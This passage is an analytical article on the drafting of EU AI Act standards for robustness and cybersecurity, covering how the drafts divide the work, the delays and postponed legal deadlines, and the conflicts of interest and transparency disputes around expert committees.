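Article 15 of the AI Act covers both robustness and cybersecurity but treats them separately. CEN's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 *Artificial intelligence*, went to public enquiry in May 2026. It covers attacks by malicious third parties, including corrupted training data, theft of confidential information and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Separate clauses on adversarial testing include rules on what testers should assume the attacker knows.

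Azouani says that robustness concerns functional correctness and prEN 18282 concerns security, and expects this division to prevent duplicate or contradictory evaluations. Under this division, Part 5 covers a road sign faded by the sun, while prEN 18282 covers a sticker designed to fool the classifier.

The boundary is less clear for the methods. Machine learning researchers commonly use "robustness" for both cases, and *Lost in Vagueness* separates them only as natural and adversarial robustness. If a formal proof shows that no change within a given range alters the output, it holds whether the change comes from camera noise or an attacker, so a provider could reasonably use it in both files. Random tests are less useful for cybersecurity, since attackers don't choose their inputs at random. The cybersecurity draft has no normative references, so it doesn't make any 24029 method compulsory.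 It also states that it doesn't guarantee protection against every attack.

### How much Part 5 will take from ISO/IEC 24029

Numalis states on its standardisation page that the European robustness requirements "will heavily rely" on the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The company has an interest in this, since its chief executive edits the series and its software helps customers meet such requirements. Azouani, who works for a testing laboratory outside Numalis, offers independent support, writing that basing the methods on the series keeps the European approach in line with international practice. However, a testing laboratory also stands to gain from common methods.

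AESIA's guide is further evidence of the series' influence in Europe. It uses the four properties in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and repeats the example of a car that must still be labelled a car when the image is rotated by 5 degrees. The agency extends the properties to decision trees and rule-based systems, which 24029 doesn't cover. The guide isn't binding, and its December 2025 revision still names prEN 18229-2 as the future standard on accuracy and robustness.

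"Heavily rely" could mean that Part 5 will make Part 2 or Part 3 a normative reference, borrow their definitions and procedures, or mention them only in its bibliography. Part 5 will very likely borrow some concepts, since Azouani's outline already uses stability, sensitivity and the domain of use. A normative reference is much less certain. Part 5's list of references will show whether there is one when the draft goes to public enquiry.

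### The case against simple reuse

The JRC brief argues that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It also finds that many ISO/IEC texts focus on how an organisation works rather than on the product, and that existing standards don't address many modern systems, such as those using generative AI.

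The complaint about organisations fits ISO/IEC 42001 much better than the 24029 series, which already concerns the behaviour of a system. The JRC itself accepts that harmonised standards can build on ISO/IEC's robustness techniques. Its earlier *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. But 24029 deals only with neural networks, while the Act also applies to other kinds of high-risk AI. Proving that an output stays stable also doesn't establish that the chosen limits protect anyone, so JTC 21 has to add the connection to risk.

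Tamponi and colleagues object more broadly that robustness depends on which aspect of performance must hold, which changes the system must withstand, and where it operates, so it isn't a fixed property of the system. They compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney cancer network with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones as well, to see whether it worked for a different population. Both teams used the same measure of performance, but neither test could replace the other because they covered different changes.

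For this reason, the paper argues that general standards alone are unlikely to fulfil the Commission's request for at least a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. It proposes general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each domain, and a repository where providers can share methods and experience. The paper appeared shortly before the draft of Part 3, so it could not take that draft's level of detail into account. The draft gives much more detailed procedures than Part 1, but it lets developers set the thresholds and covers only neural networks, so most of the objection still applies.

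Defenders of a general standard can reply that it should set the procedure and leave the thresholds to each use. The kidney cancer and tuberculosis teams could both define their domain, identify the changes that might harm patients, set a limit before testing and justify it, even though their tests would differ. The JRC similarly doubts that a standard could prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and asks instead for clear criteria for choosing measures and test conditions.

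This reply works only if the procedure constrains the provider. Otherwise a company could exclude bad weather from the domain of use, choose a lenient threshold and pass. The logging draft offers one way to prevent this. Providers answer questions about each hazardous situation, including whether the harm is irreversible, and their answers determine which additional requirements apply. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify it and trace its cause. Part 5 could do the same without setting a single figure for all systems. For instance, it could require larger test samples, or a formal proof where feasible, when a failure could cause irreversible harm.

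## Late deadlines, few experts and the commercial interests of those who draft

The European accuracy and robustness requirements are well behind schedule. The Commission's 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the AI Act standards, and the Commission later extended this to August 2025. In December 2024 a senior official at the Dutch data protection authority told Euronews that a lot remained to be done, and in April 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had little time to apply the standards even if CEN and CENELEC had met the August 2025 deadline.

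### From the 2025 deadlines to the 2026 enquiries

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The announcement names neither the drafts nor the experts, so it is unclear whether the robustness draft was among the six or whether Ioualalen joined the group.

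The boards also shortened the last stage. Normally, JTC 21 revises a draft after the public enquiry, and national bodies then hold a second, formal vote on the final text. Under the October measures, a positive enquiry vote is enough for publication, and JTC 21 leaves the comments for the next version, which it is to start preparing immediately. Suppose a national body notices during the enquiry that a robustness test does not cover combinations of conditions, such as rain and camera noise together. JTC 21 could usually correct this before publication, but with the shortcut, companies would work from a first edition that still had the gap.

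The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first major draft to reach enquiry after the decision, and it failed, so the shortcut didn't apply. According to ETUC, too few countries voted in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed a response to each comment, and experts met in London for five days in March 2026 to discuss the challenged responses. By July, ILNAS listed the standard as published.

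Other drafts reached enquiry in May 2026, long after their planned dates. The logging part of the trustworthiness framework was due on 12 February 2025 and reached enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late, according to its register entry, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The cybersecurity draft was over eight months late, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). The risk management draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May.

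The accuracy and robustness draft seemed close behind at the start of the year. WG 4 discussed the last challenges to the editor's responses on 28 and 30 January, and ETUC expected the final working-group version to go to the Commission in February, before the enquiry. JTC 21 then split the framework and opened a separate robustness project in August. The working group had finished a text by February, so a lack of drafters can't fully explain what followed. The Commission's review may have exposed problems, but neither side has published an account of it.

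There is no sign that either the accuracy or the robustness part had reached enquiry by early December 2026, so the year-end target cannot be met. The quality management standard took roughly nine months from the start of enquiry to publication. At the same pace, a robustness draft that went to enquiry in early 2027 would be published late that year, and the Commission would still have to assess it and cite it in the Official Journal.

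### The postponed duties

EU legislators responded to the delay by moving the deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, amends the AI Act. Its recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) gives the new dates in its summary of the text, which Parliament adopted by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

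| High-risk systems | Example | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of products under EU safety law | AI controller in an insulin pump | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

These dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the robustness standard is unfinished. The maker of the applicant-ranking software would then have to show compliance with Article 15 directly, without a presumption of conformity on robustness.

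The European Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, technical rules it adopts itself when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do this but might issue guidance. Three months earlier, a Commission official had said there was "no plan B" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *There's no plan B over AI Act's standards, EU Commission official says*). Guidance would help companies interpret the law, but it wouldn't give them the legal benefit of a harmonised standard.

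The amendment also reduces the number of products affected. AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will no longer automatically bring a product under the high-risk duties, provided their failure creates no risk to health or safety. Machinery will follow its own safety legislation, which must offer equivalent protection. Some manufacturers that expected to need robustness evidence under Article 15 may therefore no longer need it, at least under the AI Act.

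### Why the work is slow

Few people know how to measure the robustness of an AI system, and few of them can spend years in committee meetings. StandICT.eu appealed for specialists in accuracy and robustness, writing that the group was "urgently looking for experts". The appeal is undated but probably predates the first split in 2025, because it describes a single framework covering all five subjects. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts, so the experts or their employers bear the cost.

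*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris that draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts, reports that large companies can afford to send teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money and are often frustrated by the process. A team can divide parallel drafts among its members, but someone working alone has to choose which meetings to miss. A small company faces much the same problem when its expert is also its chief executive.

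Consensus also takes time, because experts can challenge the editor's response to a comment and the group then has to discuss it. If experts had challenged the responses to only one in ten of the 1,288 comments on the quality management draft, the London meeting would have had to settle about 26 challenges a day. A faster procedure could leave more objections unresolved, and some of them might be right.

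The legal purpose of the standards adds a difficulty that is new to many engineers. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and the links between them. Under the officials' checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources.

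The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lets developers set robustness thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with these criteria. This freedom makes it easier for experts from different industries to agree, but WG 4 has to narrow it without imposing the same limit on an insulin pump and a recruitment tool.

Gornet found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights also confuses technical specialists, who are under pressure to deliver good standards on time. The thesis argues that standards bodies avoid difficult value judgements by keeping their texts general, and that the trustworthiness framework therefore risks largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements. Robustness is easier to measure than fairness, but it involves value judgements too. Engineers can measure how often a recruitment tool changes its ranking when an applicant rewords a CV, but someone must still decide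 what rate is acceptable.

The thesis proposes standards for particular uses, much as Tamponi and colleagues do. This would make thresholds easier to set, but each use would need its own specialists, and JTC 21 has had trouble finding enough for one general text.

### The dispute over acceleration

The October measures divided the experts working on the standards. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among the hundreds involved over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith attributes these debates to the tension between meeting the August 2026 deadline, which then still applied, and getting the technical content right.

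The case for speed is that companies need something to work from. Without a standard, each provider has to decide for itself what level of robustness is appropriate, and two assessors may disagree. Large firms can pay lawyers and testing specialists to reduce that uncertainty more easily than small ones can. A published standard with some flaws might serve everyone better than a draft still being improved as the law takes effect, and JTC 21 can revise the standard later.

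The objection is that early choices are hard to reverse, because providers that have designed their tests and documents around a first edition have a reason to resist changes to it. If Gornet's findings apply here, relying on a small group of already active experts is also likely to favour organisations that can pay for regular participation. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see every draft and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. However, experts have less influence when they comment on a nearly finished text than when they help to write it.

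The quality management vote somewhat supports the more cautious side. National bodies rejected the draft, its drafters dealt with the comments, and the standard still appeared within about six months. The delay was modest, and it gave the drafters a chance to correct the text before companies relied on it. But this is only one case, and disagreements about how to test robustness could take longer to settle. Ioualalen does not appear to have commented publicly on the timetable or the October measures.

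### Numalis as drafter and supplier

Numalis markets its checking tool, Saimple, as a source of evidence for compliance with Article 15. In its marketing, the company also refers to its "direct role in drafting these standards". An expert's seat gives the expert's company no power to set the requirements alone or to certify anyone, so this role doesn't guarantee that results from Saimple will satisfy the future standard, although a customer could take it to mean that.

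Alongside the standards work, the company takes part in NoLeFa, a project on notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. It also co-launched AICET, the test behind AFNOR Spec 2401. An AFNOR Spec is a reference document that a group of interested organisations writes and agrees on through AFNOR, usually much faster than a standard. It doesn't need the wider consensus, public enquiry and national votes that a European standard normally does, so the AFNOR name alone is little evidence of how many people outside the group have examined it. It also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

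A vendor on a standards committee could benefit from how a standard is worded. If the robustness standard required providers to prove stability with formal methods wherever feasible, they would need tools such as Numalis's Saimple or its competitor PyRAT. If it required only suitable evidence of stability, many providers would probably choose ordinary testing. A proof requirement could still be justified on safety grounds, so a clause that helps Numalis would not by itself be evidence of bias. The committee would need to see a technical reason for the clause that did not depend on any product.

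A vendor also gains early knowledge, even if it doesn't change the text. Working drafts are confidential, so its expert can see where a text is heading long before most customers can. CEN and CENELEC's rules also let contributors keep using their own material commercially, as long as this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint text. A company could therefore propose its own test procedure and continue to build products around it. Competitors can join too, but they need someone with the time to attend.

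Numalis sells verification, so it has a reason to want demanding requirements, preferably ones that its own methods can meet. Critics usually worry about large AI providers, which have a reason to want light requirements because they must meet them. These interests may partly offset each other in committee, but neither necessarily matches the interests of patients or job applicants.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

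Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the Commission should require more openness, since harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group wanted the public to know the experts' affiliations and to have access to minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint concerned the Commission's supervision of them.

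In its reply, the European Commission said that the work needs people with technical and industrial expertise, and that private companies are the main users of the standards. It opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. Such a rule would exclude the companies that provide AI systems and lose their knowledge. A strict reading would probably exclude Ioualalen too. The argument is weaker against disclosure, because a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone.

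The Commission also cited a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that the sample may not be representative. If 74 respondents, just over half, belonged to those groups and none of the 49 non-respondents did, the groups would make up only 38% of eligible participants. "Independent" experts may also have clients in industry, which is why the complaint sought information about consultants' clients. Gornet also found that large companies gain an advantage from working in teams, which a headcount doesn't measure.

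Even the Commission has limited information about who sits on the committee. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Ioualalen would therefore appear there as an AFNOR appointee, with no link to Numalis. His connection to the company is public mainly because Numalis advertises it.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting with Commission staff about transparency. Her letter in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Court had not decided whether this extended to minutes or lists of participants. The Commission considered that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the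 commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish whether a particular company influenced a draft.

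### How well the safeguards answer the concern

The need for expertise is a strong argument for including Ioualalen. Many people who know how to verify neural networks work for companies that sell tools, laboratories that sell tests, or manufacturers whose products will have to pass those tests. Academics and public researchers could fill more of the seats, but Gornet's interviews suggest that many would need funding first. The EU already funds some groups that represent other interests. Its grants for all standards work, not only AI, average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC, €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and convenes JTC 21's group on risk and quality management.

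Small European companies can also counterbalance multinationals, which Gornet describes as over-represented in the European standards organisations. But a small company's conflict of interest isn't necessarily weaker. A clause on robustness testing could affect demand for Numalis's main product, whereas for a large technology group it is one concern among hundreds.

Comments and national votes offer better protection, and countries have already used their votes to reject the quality management draft. But if the robustness draft passed its enquiry, the October measures would allow publication before JTC 21 had dealt with the comments. A national body that noticed a requirement favouring one type of tool would then have to persuade enough others to reject the whole draft, or wait for the next edition. The Commission's review would be the remaining check before the standard gained legal effect.

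There is no public evidence that Ioualalen has improperly influenced a standard. Only one of the three parts he edits is devoted to formal methods, which gives some reason to doubt that he has pushed only his company's methods. But drafting is confidential, so outsiders can take only limited reassurance from this. If JTC 21 published experts' employers and the reasons for major changes, other specialists could check whether a requirement had a sound technical basis.
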